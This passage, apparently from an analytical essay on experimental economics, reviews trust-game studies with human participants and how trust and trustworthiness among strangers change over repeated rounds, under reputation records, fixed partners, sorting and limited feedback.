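If people are honest because it brings future business, they should stop being honest when no more business is coming. This produces an endgame effect, a sharp fall in cooperation in the last rounds of a game whose length everyone knows. Bolton and colleagues told everyone the number of rounds partly to look for this effect. They looked at the last two rounds together because some students made their last sale in round 29 and others in round 30.

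Shipping fell sharply near the end of the game in the two markets where buyers knew a seller's past. In the records market, a seller who had shipped their previous order had an estimated 75% chance of shipping halfway through the game and a 17% chance in the last two rounds. For partners, the corresponding chances were about 92% and 36%. Many buyers expected this decline, since buying also fell sharply.

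Among strangers, neither buying nor shipping fell significantly more in the last two rounds than the trend implied. The reputation argument predicts this, because a seller whom no future buyer can identify has as little to lose from cheating in round 3 as in round 30.

The lack of a final drop in shipping among strangers is weak evidence on its own, because hardly anyone was still buying by then and even a large fall could have gone unnoticed. The overall pattern is more convincing. Trust among strangers declined from the beginning, while in the other two markets it held up fairly well and then collapsed near the end. Boredom or fatigue would not easily explain that difference, since they should affect all three markets.

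A few sellers in the records and partners markets still shipped on what they knew was their last sale, giving up 20 cents with nothing to gain. Naivety doesn't explain that, though it might explain why buyers still bought so late, so some of the honesty in these markets was probably sincere. The size of the collapse suggests that much more of it was strategic.

### Why records worked less well than fixed pairs

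Trade was almost twice as common among partners as in the records market, although the source of a buyer's information doesn't matter in the reputation model. In that model, a seller who cheats loses future business whether buyers learn about the seller from experience or from a record.

One reason is that a buyer who tries an unknown seller provides information for everyone else. In the records market, buying from a seller who had never had an order earned 31 cents on average, compared with 35 cents for not buying. Buying from a seller who had shipped their last order earned 40 cents, so a buyer would earn more by letting others test new sellers first. A buyer with a fixed partner benefits from the test because the two will trade again. These buyers bought from an untested seller 93% of the time, compared with 77% in the records market.

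This problem doesn't arise in the model, because every seller ships early on and buyers have nothing to find out. Real sellers were less farsighted. In the first round of the records market, about 40% of those who received an order kept the money, even though sellers who shipped more often earned more over the whole game. Their mistakes made records informative but also made it costly to buy first.

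Another reason is that buyers reacted to how other sellers had treated them. In the records market, when a seller had shipped the previous order, buyers bought 67% of the time if their own last purchase had arrived, but 58% of the time if someone had cheated them. So honest sellers lost some business because other sellers had cheated. Buyers whose last purchase had gone well were also more willing to buy from sellers who had cheated. With fixed pairs, the buyer's own experience is the seller's record, and a seller who had shipped the last order got the next one about 97% of the time.

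In *Information value and externalities in reputation building*, Bolton, Ockenfels and Ebeling (2011) found that people building a reputation in two kinds of game behaved more predictably than theory implies. This makes information about their past more valuable, but a player who meets them only once can't use what he or she learns from that meeting.

Fixed pairs in this experiment could also take revenge. The partners kept switching roles, so a buyer who had been cheated could refuse to ship when their turn came to sell. In the records market, sellers saw nothing about a buyer's past, so cheats didn't face this punishment. The partners' lead might therefore have come partly from revenge rather than better incentives to build a reputation.

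A later experiment makes this less likely to be the main explanation. Bolton, Loebbecke and Ockenfels (2008), in *How Social Reputation Networks Interact with Competition in Anonymous Online Trading*, gave each student a fixed role as buyer or seller for two markets of 15 rounds each. Buyers who met a new seller every round and saw full records achieved 58% of the possible gains from trade, compared with 79% for fixed pairs. The paper calls the first group "strangers", but the strangers in the 2004 experiment did not see full records. Both groups again stopped trusting and shipping in the final rounds.

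The experimenters then let each buyer choose between two sellers. The gains rose to 81% with new sellers and 87% when buyers could stay with the same one. The remaining gap wasn't statistically significant. When buyers can choose, a seller with a bad record loses sales to a rival, so a good record is worth more. Records can work nearly as well as lasting relationships, at least when they are accurate and buyers have alternatives.

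### Farmers who kept the same partner

Students at one American university may not be typical, and few researchers have measured how trust changes over rounds among other people. Vélez, Trujillo and colleagues did so with farmers in a coffee-growing region of Colombia. Their study, *Prosocial Behavior and Subjective Insecurity in Violent Contexts* (2016), examined how feeling unsafe affects trust and cooperation. They ran an investment game in four municipalities in 2011 and again in 2014, with about 160 pairs each time.

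Both players received 3,000 pesos in each of five rounds. In 2011, trustors sent 46% of their money on average. The amount fell slightly over the rounds, but the decline was only weakly significant. In 2014, trustors sent 37% on average, with no significant change from round to round.

These farmers had the same anonymous partner for all five rounds, so the study is weak evidence about strangers. It is better compared with the partners market, where trust also stayed fairly stable until the end. The farmers showed no clear endgame effect. Trustees returned an amount equal to 64% of the tripled money in 2011 and 52% in 2014, far above the one-third needed to break even, and neither figure changed significantly over the rounds. Perhaps five rounds were too few for strategic play to develop. The farmers also knew most of the other people in their sessions, so even an anonymous partner was probably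 a neighbor.

Vélez and colleagues ran a sixth round in which everyone got a new partner. This round could have shown whether the farmers trusted less when the relationship ended, but the researchers left it out of their analysis.

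## Which side changes, the trustor or the trustee

In the strangers market, buyers bought less and sellers shipped less as the rounds went by. Sellers may have become less honest, and buyers may have noticed. Or sellers may have stayed much the same while buyers, who had started out too hopeful, slowly learned how honest sellers were. The buyer-seller experiment can't easily separate these explanations because each student played both roles. A student who kept a buyer's money without shipping in round 12 might have been reacting to being cheated as a buyer in round 11.

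Bohnet and Huck kept the roles fixed, so each of their participants was a trustor or a trustee for the whole experiment.

### Ten rounds, then ten more with strangers

They recruited 312 people for 20 rounds of their yes-or-no trust game, which has a break-even return rate of 40%.

Everyone knew that the rounds came in two blocks of ten. In the first block, 96 people played with a randomly drawn partner each round and knew nothing about that person's past. Another 114 also changed partners, but trustors saw how their trustee had behaved before. The remaining 102 kept the same partner. In the second block, everyone played with strangers and saw no record of their past behavior.

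| Matching in rounds 1–10 | Trust rate, rounds 1–10 | Trust rate, rounds 11–20 | Return rate, rounds 1–10 | Return rate, rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 32% | 23% | 30% | 18% |
| Strangers with records | 43% | 19% | 55% | 18% |
| Fixed partners | 59% | 32% | 61% | 28% |

From the start, trustors who played with strangers throughout earned less by trusting than by declining. At a return rate of 30%, they earned 45 cents on average when they trusted, compared with 50 cents when they declined. At 18%, trusting earned them only 39 cents.

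Records changed trustees' behavior more than trustors'. They raised the return rate by 25 percentage points, which made trusting profitable, but raised the trust rate by only 11 points, a weakly significant difference. Bohnet and Huck suggest that the benefits of records are less obvious to people than those of dealing with the same person again, and that trustors were too pessimistic about records.

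### How each side reacted

To find out what drove the changes, Bohnet and Huck ran separate regressions for trustors and trustees on rounds 11–20. The regressions estimate how a person's chance of trusting or repaying depends on the round, what has happened to that person so far, and what Bohnet and Huck call the person's type. A trustor's type is whether they trusted in the first round, and a trustee's type is how often they repaid in the first ten rounds.

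Trustors reacted strongly to recent experience. In the group that played with strangers throughout, a trustor whose trustees had always repaid since round 11 was about 44 percentage points more likely to trust again than one whose trustees never had. Trustors see repayment only when they trust, so this gap could arise because more trusting people see more repayment. But when Bohnet and Huck looked separately at people who had trusted in round 1 and people who hadn't, the effect was still about 40 points in each group.

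Trustors also became less trusting by about 3 points per round, even when their experience stayed the same. The total drop between round 11 and round 20 was 28 points. This is odd, because strangers have no more reason to cheat in round 20 than in round 11.

By contrast, trustees' type made a significant difference to whether they repaid, while the round and the amount of trust they had received did not. In the group that played with strangers throughout, a trustee who had always repaid in the first ten rounds was 49 percentage points more likely to repay later than one who never had.

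Among trustees who had played with a fixed partner or a visible record, past honesty predicted almost nothing. This fits the reputation argument, because when trustees repay only to win future business, their repayments don't show what they will do once that incentive is gone.

Bohnet and Huck conclude that the apparent decline in returns over time is "an artifact of the matching" and that trustors seem to expect a decline that doesn't occur.

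### How an average can fall when nobody changes

The return rate counts only trustees whom someone trusted, so it depends on which trustees those are. Suppose a session has ten trustors and ten trustees, and four of the trustees always repay while six never do. In an early round, five trustors trust, and three of them happen to meet a trustee who repays, so the return rate is 60%. In a later round, four trustors trust and only one meets a trustee who repays. The return rate is now 25%, although no trustee has changed. If all ten trustors had trusted both times, the rate would have been 40% in both rounds.

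With strangers, this kind of selection has to be luck, because trustors don't know which trustees are honest. The return rate in the example could just as easily have gone up. Luck could also explain Bohnet and Huck's results, because their numbers are small. The 48 trustors in their strangers group trusted about 154 times in the first ten rounds and 110 times in the next ten. If all the trustees' decisions were independent, a gap between 30% and 18% would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The real probability is higher because the same trustees decided repeatedly.

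There is even reason to expect selection to raise the return rate over time. Trustors in sessions with many honest trustees get repaid more, so they keep trusting for longer, and a growing share of trustees' decisions should come from those sessions.

The regression also does not rule out a real change in trustees. It estimates a fall of 0.7 points per round, but the true figure could be anything from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 3. It also covers only rounds 11–20, while the drop from 30% to 18% is between the first ten rounds and the last ten. So Bohnet and Huck have good evidence that trustors change, but only weak evidence that trustees don't. Asking every trustee in every round what they would do if trusted would have given a clearer answer, because the return rate would then include all trustees.

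### Sellers who did become less honest

Bolton and colleagues found a clear decline among sellers in their strangers market. Their regression accounts for lasting differences between sellers, and if sellers weren't changing, a trend at least that strong would appear in fewer than one in a thousand experiments.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. The sellers' estimated chance of shipping fell by a little over one percentage point per round, well within the range consistent with Bohnet and Huck's estimate. Still, sellers might have changed more than Bohnet and Huck's trustees for a few reasons.

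The most obvious difference is that the sellers were also buyers. Bolton and colleagues suggest that buyers stop buying because they may not want to cooperate in a market that has exploited them. A cheated buyer could also retaliate by cheating the next person who orders from them. Nobody could cheat Bohnet and Huck's trustees. At worst, a trustor could decline to trust them, and this had no measurable effect on their honesty. The buyer-seller experiment doesn't show whether being cheated made sellers less honest, because the regression for sellers leaves out how other sellers had treated them.

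Timing could matter as well. The regression for sellers starts in round 1, while Bohnet and Huck's starts in round 11. If trustees become less honest in the first few rounds and then level off, only the seller regression would show the decline.

The payoffs, on the other hand, make the difference harder to explain. When a seller ships, both players end up with 50 cents, so a seller who dislikes being ahead has a lasting reason to ship. In Bohnet and Huck's game, a trustee who repays ends up with 40 cents and the trustor with 80, while a trustee who doesn't repay gets 90 and leaves the trustor with 30. The pair gets 120 cents either way. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, where *a* is the weight on being behind and *b* the weight on being ahead, a trustee would repay only if

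40 − 40*a* > 90 − 60*b*, or 60*b* > 50 + 40*a*.

This can never be true within the model's limits on *b*. The 30% of trustees who repaid strangers must have had some other motive, such as reciprocity or guilt, or they may not have thought the game through. Honesty with these causes seems more likely to fade than honesty based on a dislike of unequal payoffs, yet the decline was clearer in the game where equality favors honesty.

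### Holding the other side constant

It is easier to tell whether one side changes when the other side can't. Kuwabara (2015), in *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?*, fixed one side by using simulated partners, whom participants believed were real people. Students played over several days on a website that looked like a market for professional services.

In one experiment, all participants were trustors. They had 10 points per round and could spend any number of them to hire an agent by the hour. Good work tripled the points spent and bad work halved them, so hiring gained points on average if more than 20% of agents did good work. The agents were simulated and always did good work. One group of 30 students, who met a new agent every round and had no protection against bad work, spent between 30% and 40% of their points throughout the first eight rounds.

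Trust didn't decline when every stranger repaid, which supports the idea that it normally declines at least partly because some strangers don't repay. The comparison is imperfect, since Bohnet and Huck's trustors became less trusting even when their experience stayed the same. Perfect repayment also didn't raise trust much, although a 20% repayment rate would have been enough to make hiring profitable.

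In the other experiment, 83 students were agents who decided how many of 10 hours to work well. Each hour earned them 1 point if they worked well and 3 if they worked badly. Because the clients were simulated, no human trustor's choices affected which agents got work. Kuwabara compared agents who lost a reputation system after 20 rounds with agents who had dealt with strangers without one from the start. After losing the system, the first group did more good work than the strangers group did in its last three rounds, but not more than the strangers group did in its first three.

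This suggests that the agents in the strangers group were more honest at the start than later. That fits the idea that trustees change early and then level off, and selection can't explain the difference. But there were only 21 of these agents, and the comparison was designed to test something else.

### What fixed partners left behind

Bohnet and Huck asked whether a good environment makes people more trusting or trustworthy after it ends. Standard theory predicts no lasting effect, because everyone faces the same incentives in rounds 11–20.

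Trustors mostly behaved as the theory predicts. They ignored what they had learned under different conditions, so a trustor whose fixed partner had been reliable wasn't noticeably more willing to trust strangers afterwards. Among trustors who had met strangers all along, early experience seemed to matter, though the effect was only weakly significant.

Trustees who had previously played with a fixed partner repaid strangers 28% of the time, compared with 18% in the other two groups. Bohnet and Huck think a close relationship "breeds genuine trustworthiness". A visible record raised returns almost as much as a fixed partner did while it was in place, but it had no lasting effect.

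The evidence for a lasting effect is weak. Bohnet and Huck ran only four or five sessions of each kind, and when they compared session averages, the return rate after fixed partners was not significantly higher than among people who had met strangers throughout. The difference from the records group was weakly significant. Their regression puts the effect of fixed partners at 65 points, but other terms cancel most of it, which makes the number hard to interpret, and the gap in the averages is 10 points. The return rate of these trustees also seems to have fallen by about 4 points per round in the second block, a steeper decline than in the strangers group, though not significantly. If fixed partners did make people more honest, the effect may have been wearing off.

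It also wasn't enough to make trust pay. A return rate of 28% is still well below the break-even rate of 40%. (Whether people bring habits from repeated dealings outside the laboratory is a separate question.)

### What contracts and reputation systems left behind

Kuwabara found nearly the opposite pattern. Before moving to an unprotected market, some trustors spent eight rounds with a fixed agent, some saw agents' reputation scores, and some had a contract that gave agents a 90% chance of a fine for bad work.

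| Protection in the first eight rounds | Trust in strangers afterwards, compared with people who never had protection |
|---|---|
| Contract | Lower |
| Fixed agent | About the same |
| Reputation scores | Higher, by about 1.6 of 10 points |

Agents who had lost the same kinds of protection ranked in the same order, although those who had lost contracts were only marginally less honest than agents who had never had any enforcement.

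Contracts had produced nearly full trust while they lasted, so an unprotected market may have looked scarier by contrast. Kuwabara tested this by cutting the chance of a fine to 50%, which brought trust under contracts down to its level under reputation scores. After both systems ended, people who had used reputation scores were still more trusting and more trustworthy than people who had used contracts.

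Kuwabara's explanation is that people learn about themselves by taking moderate risks. Someone who hires a stranger because of a good rating comes to see themselves as a trusting person, while someone with a contract can attribute the decision to the contract. To test this, Kuwabara had eBay users play an investment game and asked them for their feedback scores either before or after it. Those with more positive feedback sent and returned more, but only if they had reported their scores before playing. This fits the explanation, although none of the experiments measured how people saw themselves.

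Kuwabara thinks reputation had no lasting effect in Bohnet and Huck's experiment because real partners didn't cooperate enough. That is plausible, since trustees with records repaid only 55% of the time, while Kuwabara's simulated agents always did good work. (Kuwabara also says that the records covered only one previous round, but Bohnet and Huck don't say that.) The simulated strangers in Kuwabara's second phase also always did good work, and the phase lasted only three or four rounds. So Kuwabara didn't test whether the extra trust would last if strangers sometimes cheated, as real ones do.

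Other researchers have also found that strong incentives can do harm. *Reverberation effect of communication in a public goods game* describes an experiment in which people paid well to contribute to a common pot contributed less once the payments fell, possibly less than people who had never received them. Asanov and Vannuccini (2015), in *Short- and Long-run Effects of External Interventions on Trust*, tried a milder version in a repeated investment game. Subsidizing trustors didn't raise trust during the subsidy or after it, but suggesting how much to invest did.

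Bohnet and Baytelman (2007), in *Institutions and Trust*, asked 353 senior executives what they would do with a hypothetical $100 in an anonymous one-shot trust game and in four versions with more protection, including one with punishment and one with five rounds. Protection raised both trust and the repayment that people expected. But in every protected version, the amount trustors sent was less closely related to how generous they were in a tripled dictator game. Trustees showed no such change in motives. The study didn't test whether generosity remains a weaker motive for trustors after protection is removed.

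Enforcement can encourage good behavior rather than crowd it out. Engl, Riedl and Weber (2021), in *Spillover Effects of Institutions on Cooperative Behavior, Preferences, and Beliefs*, had groups play two identical public goods games and enforced cooperation in only one. People cooperated more in the other game as well. In a 2017 working paper, Engl and colleagues estimated this spillover at up to 30% to 40% of the direct effect and found that people came to expect more cooperation from others, including strangers. The enforced game was still in place while their participants played the other one, whereas Kuwabara's participants had lost their contracts.

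## What trustors learn from the partners they meet

Trust stayed level among the students in Kuwabara's study when every agent they hired did good work, but those agents were simulated. Rigdon and colleagues gave some trustors better experiences with real strangers by secretly pairing trusting trustors with trustworthy trustees. They compared these trustors with others who met trustees at random.

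### Sorting players without telling them

The players were 124 undergraduates at the University of Arizona, split into eight sessions of 14 or 16. Each player kept the same role for all 20 rounds. Trustors earned 20 (worth one US dollar) for playing safe, 25 after repayment and 15 after betrayal, so trusting broke even at a return rate of 50%.

After each round, the computer gave every player a score between 0 and 1. A trustor's score was the share of the last five rounds in which they had trusted. A trustee's score was the share of the last five rounds in which they were trusted that ended with them repaying, so it didn't fall when a trustor declined to trust them. In four of the sessions, the computer ranked trustors and trustees separately by score and paired the top trustor with the top trustee, the second with the second, and so on. In the other four sessions, it paired people at random.

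The idea behind the sorting comes from evolutionary game theory, in which a few cooperators can survive among defectors if they meet each other often enough. Rigdon and colleagues kept the sorting secret because a selfish trustee who knew about it would have a reason to repay in order to get more trusting partners later. Everyone read the same instructions, which said only that they would have a new counterpart each period.

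| Rounds | Random: trust rate | Random: return rate | Random: average from trusting | Sorted: trust rate | Sorted: return rate | Sorted: average from trusting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 51% | 47% | 19.7 | 54% | 51% | 20.1 |
| 6–10 | 37% | 43% | 19.3 | 50% | 73% | 22.3 |
| 11–15 | 38% | 39% | 18.9 | 52% | 84% | 23.4 |
| 16–20 | 27% | 51% | 20.1 | 53% | 84% | 23.4 |

*A trustor who declined to trust always earned 20.*

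The two groups started out almost the same, but trust fell by nearly half under random pairing and stayed just above 50% under sorting. In the last five rounds, the differences in trust and repayment were statistically significant.

Over the whole experiment, trusting earned an average of 19.5 under random pairing and 22.3 under sorting. Randomly paired trustors would have earned slightly more by never trusting, so those who gave up were mostly right to do so. In the last five rounds, however, when trust was rarest, trustees repaid 21 of the 41 trustors who still trusted them, which made trusting marginally profitable. With so few decisions, this could easily be luck, and trustors could see only their own outcomes.

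The return rate under random pairing does not decline steadily, which fits Bohnet and Huck's view that mainly trustors change their behavior. Rigdon and colleagues do report a regression in which trustworthiness falls significantly over the rounds, but it uses all 1,240 pairings, and trustees had a decision to make in only about 565 of them. They apparently counted rounds without trust as rounds without repayment, which would make the fall in trust look like a fall in trustworthiness.

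The return rate rose from 51% to 84% under sorting, but this could have happened without anyone becoming more honest. Sorting matches trusting trustors with trustees who repay, so trustees who don't repay are trusted less often and count for less in the average. Seventeen of the 32 trustees in these sessions repaid the first time someone trusted them. If trustors had ended up trusting only those 17, and all of them had kept repaying, the return rate would have reached 100% without any trustee behaving differently.

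### Two groups behind a steady average

The trust rate stayed steady under sorting, but by round 10 about half of the trustors were playing safe, and most of the others were trusting trustees who repaid them.

Rigdon and colleagues also classified trustors as cooperators if they trusted in round 1, and trustees as cooperators if they repaid at their first opportunity. The two groups of trustors started out about equally cooperative, with 16 of 30 cooperators under random pairing and 17 of 32 under sorting. In the last ten rounds, the games of these initial cooperators ended in trust and repayment 62% of the time under sorting, compared with 18% under random pairing. For everyone else, sorting made no significant difference.

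Rigdon and colleagues conclude that random pairing crowds out cooperation and that sorting protects it. That seems right for people who were already willing to cooperate. It's less clear what the experiment shows about cautious trustors, because sorting paired them with the least trustworthy trustees. One who took a chance in round 12 would probably have lost money, which would have been a good reason to go back to playing safe.

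The results show that good experiences sustain trust, but not why. Trustors who met honest partners may have come to expect repayment, or they may have enjoyed cooperating with people who cooperated with them. Rigdon and colleagues didn't ask trustors what they expected.

### What trustors don't find out

Trustors in these games find out whether a trustee repays only if they trust, because otherwise the trustee never gets to choose. Someone who expects too much of strangers will therefore keep trusting and discover the mistake, but someone who expects too little can go on declining indefinitely without learning that they are wrong.

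Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010), in *Why So Cynical?*, tested whether this one-sided feedback makes people too pessimistic. Participants watched short videos of other people and decided whether to trust each one in a yes-or-no game. Some never learned what the people in the videos had done. Others learned it only about the people they had trusted, as in an ordinary trust game. A third group learned it about everyone, including those they had refused to trust.

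Jeremy Dean's *The Trust Gap*, an article on the psychology site PsyBlog, reports that the experiment had 120 participants and used 56 videos. The game worked like Fetchenhauer and Dunning's $5 game, but with €7.50 at stake, so trusting was again profitable if more than half of the people in the videos repaid. Participants estimated that 52% would, which would have made trusting barely worthwhile, but 80% did.

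In the group that always got feedback, the estimate rose to 71%, and participants handed over the money 70% of the time, becoming more trusting as the videos went on. *Trust as a personal resource*, by Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues, reports that people in the other two groups didn't notice that their initial skepticism had been unwarranted. Paying participants for accurate estimates didn't cure the pessimism, so carelessness alone doesn't explain it.

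The 2010 abstract describes the full-feedback group's cynicism as "reduced", while the later account describes the bias as having vanished. An estimate of 71% against a true rate of 80% fits "reduced" better.

It is a little puzzling that people who got feedback only after trusting didn't improve. Suppose one of them trusted 28 of the 56 people and 22 repaid. That rate, about 80%, should have been a pleasant surprise. To go on believing that only 52% of all 56 were trustworthy, this person would have to assume that just 7 of the 28 people they refused would have repaid. Participants may have assumed this, since they had seen each person's face and could have credited the good results to their own skill at spotting honest people. If so, besides seeing too few outcomes, trustors fill in the missing ones with what they already believed.

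The same kind of pessimism also appears outside the student population. Fetchenhauer and colleagues describe 51 seminars with senior managers of an international bank, and in every one the participants underestimated each other's trustworthiness by at least 15%. Across many studies of this kind, about three quarters of trustees repay, and people underestimate this share by 20% to 30%.

These return rates are much higher than in the experiments where trust declines. Rigdon and colleagues' randomly paired trustees repaid only 45% of the time, and trustors also lost money on average by trusting strangers in the experiments by Bolton and colleagues and by Bohnet and Huck. One-sided feedback can't be the main reason for the decline in such games, because a trustor with complete information should also have stopped trusting. It matters more when trusting makes money on average and some people stop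 anyway.

### An invented example

With the payoffs that Rigdon and colleagues used, if 60% of trustees repaid, trusting would earn 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 15 = 21 on average, compared with 20 for playing safe. A trustor who knew the odds would therefore trust every time.

Our trustors don't know the odds that a partner will repay. They start out as if they had already met five strangers, three of whom repaid, so their first estimate of 60% happens to be right. After each round in which they trust, they add the result to their count. They trust only while their estimate is at least 50%.

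A trustor whose first partner betrays them has a count of three repayments out of six, or 50%, and keeps trusting. If the second partner also betrays them, the count is three out of seven, or 43%, and they stop. In general, the estimate drops below 50% once the trustor has experienced two more betrayals than repayments. After they stop, they see no more outcomes, so the estimate stays the same and they never trust again.

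How many trustors does this happen to? Let *h* be the chance that betrayals ever get ahead of repayments by one. There is a 40% chance that this happens immediately, with the first partner. There is a 60% chance that the first partner repays, and then betrayals have to catch up by one and gain another one, each with chance *h*. So

*h* = 0.4 + 0.6*h*²

The equation has two solutions, 1 and 2/3. The correct one is 2/3, because repayments are more common than betrayals and some trustors build up a lead in repayments that they never lose. To get ahead by two, betrayals must get ahead by one twice, so the chance is (2/3)², or 4/9. About 44% of trustors therefore eventually stop trusting, even though trusting is profitable and their initial estimate was correct.

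Most trustors who stop trusting do so early. After two rounds, 16% have stopped, after ten rounds 34%, and after twenty 39%. The trust rate averages 89% in rounds 1–5 and 62% in rounds 16–20. The trustors who stopped have merely had bad luck, though an experimenter might conclude from the decline that they were learning how untrustworthy strangers are.

The result depends a lot on what trustors believe at the start:

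| Trustor starts as if | First estimate | Stops when betrayals lead by | Share who eventually stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 strangers had repaid | 50% | 1 | 67% |
| 3 of 5 had repaid | 60% | 2 | 44% |
| 6 of 10 had repaid | 60% | 3 | 30% |
| 4 of 5 had repaid | 80% | 4 | 20% |

*In every row, 60% of trustees actually repay.*

The trustors in the second and third rows have the same estimate, but the one in the third row has more imagined experience behind it and so reacts less to each betrayal. The trustor in the last row is too optimistic but does best, because optimism keeps them trusting through a run of bad luck. A trustor who starts as if only two of five partners had repaid never trusts, and so never finds out that they are wrong.

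The Japanese psychologist Toshio Yamagishi proposed something similar about people outside the laboratory. As Carter and Weber (2010) summarize his idea in *Generalized trust and lie detection*, people who readily trust others take more social risks and so get cheated more often, but they also see more of how people behave and get better at telling who will cheat. Trusting people would then be better informed than suspicious people, contrary to the usual stereotype. The invented trustors can't tell one stranger from another, but those who keep trusting do end up with better estimates. Their estimates approach 60%, while the estimates of those who stopped usually stay just below 50%.

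If trustors saw what every trustee would have done, as in the full-feedback group in *Why So Cynical?*, those who had stopped trusting would keep learning about new strangers, 60% of whom would have repaid. Their estimates of the share who repay would climb back above 50%, and in the long run everyone would trust.

The example leaves out the information a trustor gains by trusting a stranger, which is a good reason to keep trusting. A trustor with an estimate of 43% expects to lose about 0.7 by trusting once more, but might discover that strangers are more trustworthy than they seemed. That information is more useful when more rounds remain, so stopping after two betrayals would be silly with hundreds of rounds left but might be sensible with five. Real trustors probably also trust again now and then after they stop, which would let them correct their mistakes.

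If the return rate in the example is 45%, as it was for Rigdon and colleagues' randomly paired trustors, betrayals are more common than repayments and every trustor who follows the rule eventually stops trusting. About 79% of those who start trusting have stopped after twenty rounds. This time they are right to stop, because trusting earns only 19.5 on average. So trust can decline because trustors find out that strangers aren't reliable enough, or because unlucky trustors stop trusting and can't find out that strangers are reliable. The trust rate falls in much the same way in both cases, so telling them apart requires checking whether trusting would have earned more than not trusting.

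### Learning about a partner one meets again

Most research on learning in trust games concerns partners who meet repeatedly. Duncan, Sganzerla and colleagues (2025), in *Trust learning in the repeated trust game*, combined 68 such studies with more than 8,000 participants, but they had the data they needed for only a little over half of the eligible articles. Some studies used real people as partners, and others used computer programs that followed a fixed pattern and that participants saw as human or humanlike.

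The researchers measured learning as the change in a participant's trust in a given partner between the first round and the last. They expressed this change in standard deviations to compare studies with different stakes. They then checked which study features were associated with larger or smaller changes.

The partner's behavior had by far the largest effect on how trust changed. When a partner returned 50% of the multiplied money instead of 25%, the change in trust in that partner was about three quarters of a standard deviation more positive. The length of the game, the size of the multiplier, and participants' age, sex and continent had no significant effect, although the multiplier's effect came close to significance. In eight studies that compared partners from the participant's own group with outsiders, group membership made no significant difference to learning.

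A simpler version of the analysis gives a rough estimate of the return at which trust holds steady: about 42% of the multiplied money, for partners about whom participants had no good or bad prior information. A trustor whose money triples breaks even at 33%, so trust would tend to shrink even toward partners who are slightly profitable. The 42% is imprecise because the studies used different multipliers and because it includes the last round of each game, when trustors who know the game is ending may trust less regardless of what they have learned.

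Participants also lost more trust, or gained less, when playing with real people than with programs. The difference was only just significant. Duncan and colleagues attributed it to the endgame effect, since a real partner may cheat in the last round, while a program with a fixed pattern doesn't.

Some of the studies told participants what a partner would have done even in rounds when they hadn't trusted that partner. Duncan and colleagues expected this to help people learn, but it had no significant effect. Such feedback made a large difference in the video experiment, though the two results may be compatible, for two reasons. First, participants who meet the same partner twenty times can find out what that partner is like by trusting occasionally, so they need the extra feedback less. Second, the analysis tested whether the feedback made trust rise more on average. Feedback should raise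 trust in honest partners and lower it in dishonest ones, and the two effects could cancel out. A better test would be whether feedback makes people respond more strongly to the partner's return rate.

One finding does fit the idea that avoiding people prevents learning. In 13 studies, researchers gave participants information about a partner's honesty or morals beforehand. The partner's return rate affected trust only about a third as strongly when this information was negative as when it was neutral. Duncan and colleagues suggest that people avoid partners with bad reputations from the start, and so see less evidence of how they behave. Participants may also have trusted these partners so little at first that their trust could hardly fall further.

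This evidence doesn't directly show what people learn about strangers. A trustor who is betrayed three times by the same partner learns a lot about that partner but rather little about anyone else, while a trustor betrayed by three different strangers learns something about strangers in general. The sessions that Rigdon and colleagues ran had only seven or eight trustees, so betrayals by three of them were quite informative about the rest. They would be less informative in a large market.

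### One stranger's conduct and trust in the next

A betrayal is evidence about strangers, so a trustor should lower their estimate of how trustworthy strangers are. But people might react more strongly than the evidence justifies. Schwerter and Zimmermann (2019), in *Determinants of Trust*, tested this by giving people an uninformative experience and then having them play a trust game with somebody else.

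The experiment took place at the University of Bonn. Each participant first worked alongside another student on a dull task, correctly typing ten long strings of letters and numbers. Together they earned €10, and the other student then decided whether to split it evenly or keep it all. Keeping it all was unfair, since both had done the same work. Afterwards, the experimenters told all participants that exactly half of the students who made this choice had shared, so the cheated participants and those who had received €5 had the same information about how common selfishness was.

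Next, the participants became trustors. They had €5 and could send any part of it to a trustee, who had not taken part in the typing task. The trustee received double the amount sent and could return as much as they liked. The trustors also predicted how much trustees would return.

Low pay could put people in a bad mood or make them feel poor, no matter who was responsible for it. To account for this, Schwerter and Zimmermann ran a second version in which people did the typing alone and a random draw decided whether they got their €5.

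| What happened before the trust game | Average sent, out of €5 | Expected return on each €1 sent |
|---|---|---|
| Another student shared the money | €2.49 | €0.91 |
| Another student kept the money | €1.13 | €0.60 |
| Random draw paid €5 | €1.57 | €0.68 |
| Random draw paid nothing | €1.28 | €0.77 |

People who had met a fair student sent more than twice as much to a new stranger as people who had met a selfish one. A lucky draw made no significant difference. The student's conduct also had a significantly larger effect than the draw, which rules out explanations based on money or on disappointment alone.

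Expectations moved in the same direction. People whom another student had treated fairly expected trustees to return 91 cents for each euro sent, compared with 60 cents among those who had not been treated fairly. This gap is odd if people reason correctly from what they know, because both groups knew that half of the students had shared. When Schwerter and Zimmermann asked at the end, 84 of 95 trustors still remembered that figure, and the results held among those 84 alone. The likely explanation is that a vivid personal experience comes to mind more easily than a statistic when people predict what the next stranger will do.

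Trustors gave their predictions after deciding how much to send, so they might have adjusted the predictions to justify their choice. In a second experiment, participants only made predictions, and earned more for accurate ones. Their predictions again depended on how another person had treated them, not on how a random draw had turned out.

Schwerter and Zimmermann warn against comparing the amounts people sent after working with another student with the amounts they sent after the random draw. The people who had worked with another student had also learned that half of such students shared, which could have changed their trust by itself. The table is therefore not good evidence that kindness raises trust more than unfairness lowers it, even though €1.13 is close to the amounts sent after the random draw and €2.49 is well above them.

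The experiment measured trust immediately after a single experience, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasts. But in a trust game with a new partner every round, the next decision also comes right after the last experience. If trustors overreact to a betrayal, some will stop trusting sooner than the invented trustors did. A repayment should have the opposite effect, but in games where most strangers don't repay, trustors get more bad surprises than good ones.

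Overreaction to personal experience could also help explain why the social history report in the 1995 investment game hardly changed what trustors sent. Trustors saw a table of the choices made by 32 earlier pairs, which is much more evidence than one person collects in a few rounds, but none of it came from their own experience.

People may also generalize from only some of the people they meet. Yao et al. (2017), in *Understanding the trust deficit*, connect the general lack of trust in strangers in China to *guanxi*, the personal ties that separate insiders from outsiders. They predicted that good experiences with outsiders, but not with insiders, would increase trust in strangers. In three experiments, people trusted strangers more after receiving support, help or trust from outsiders.

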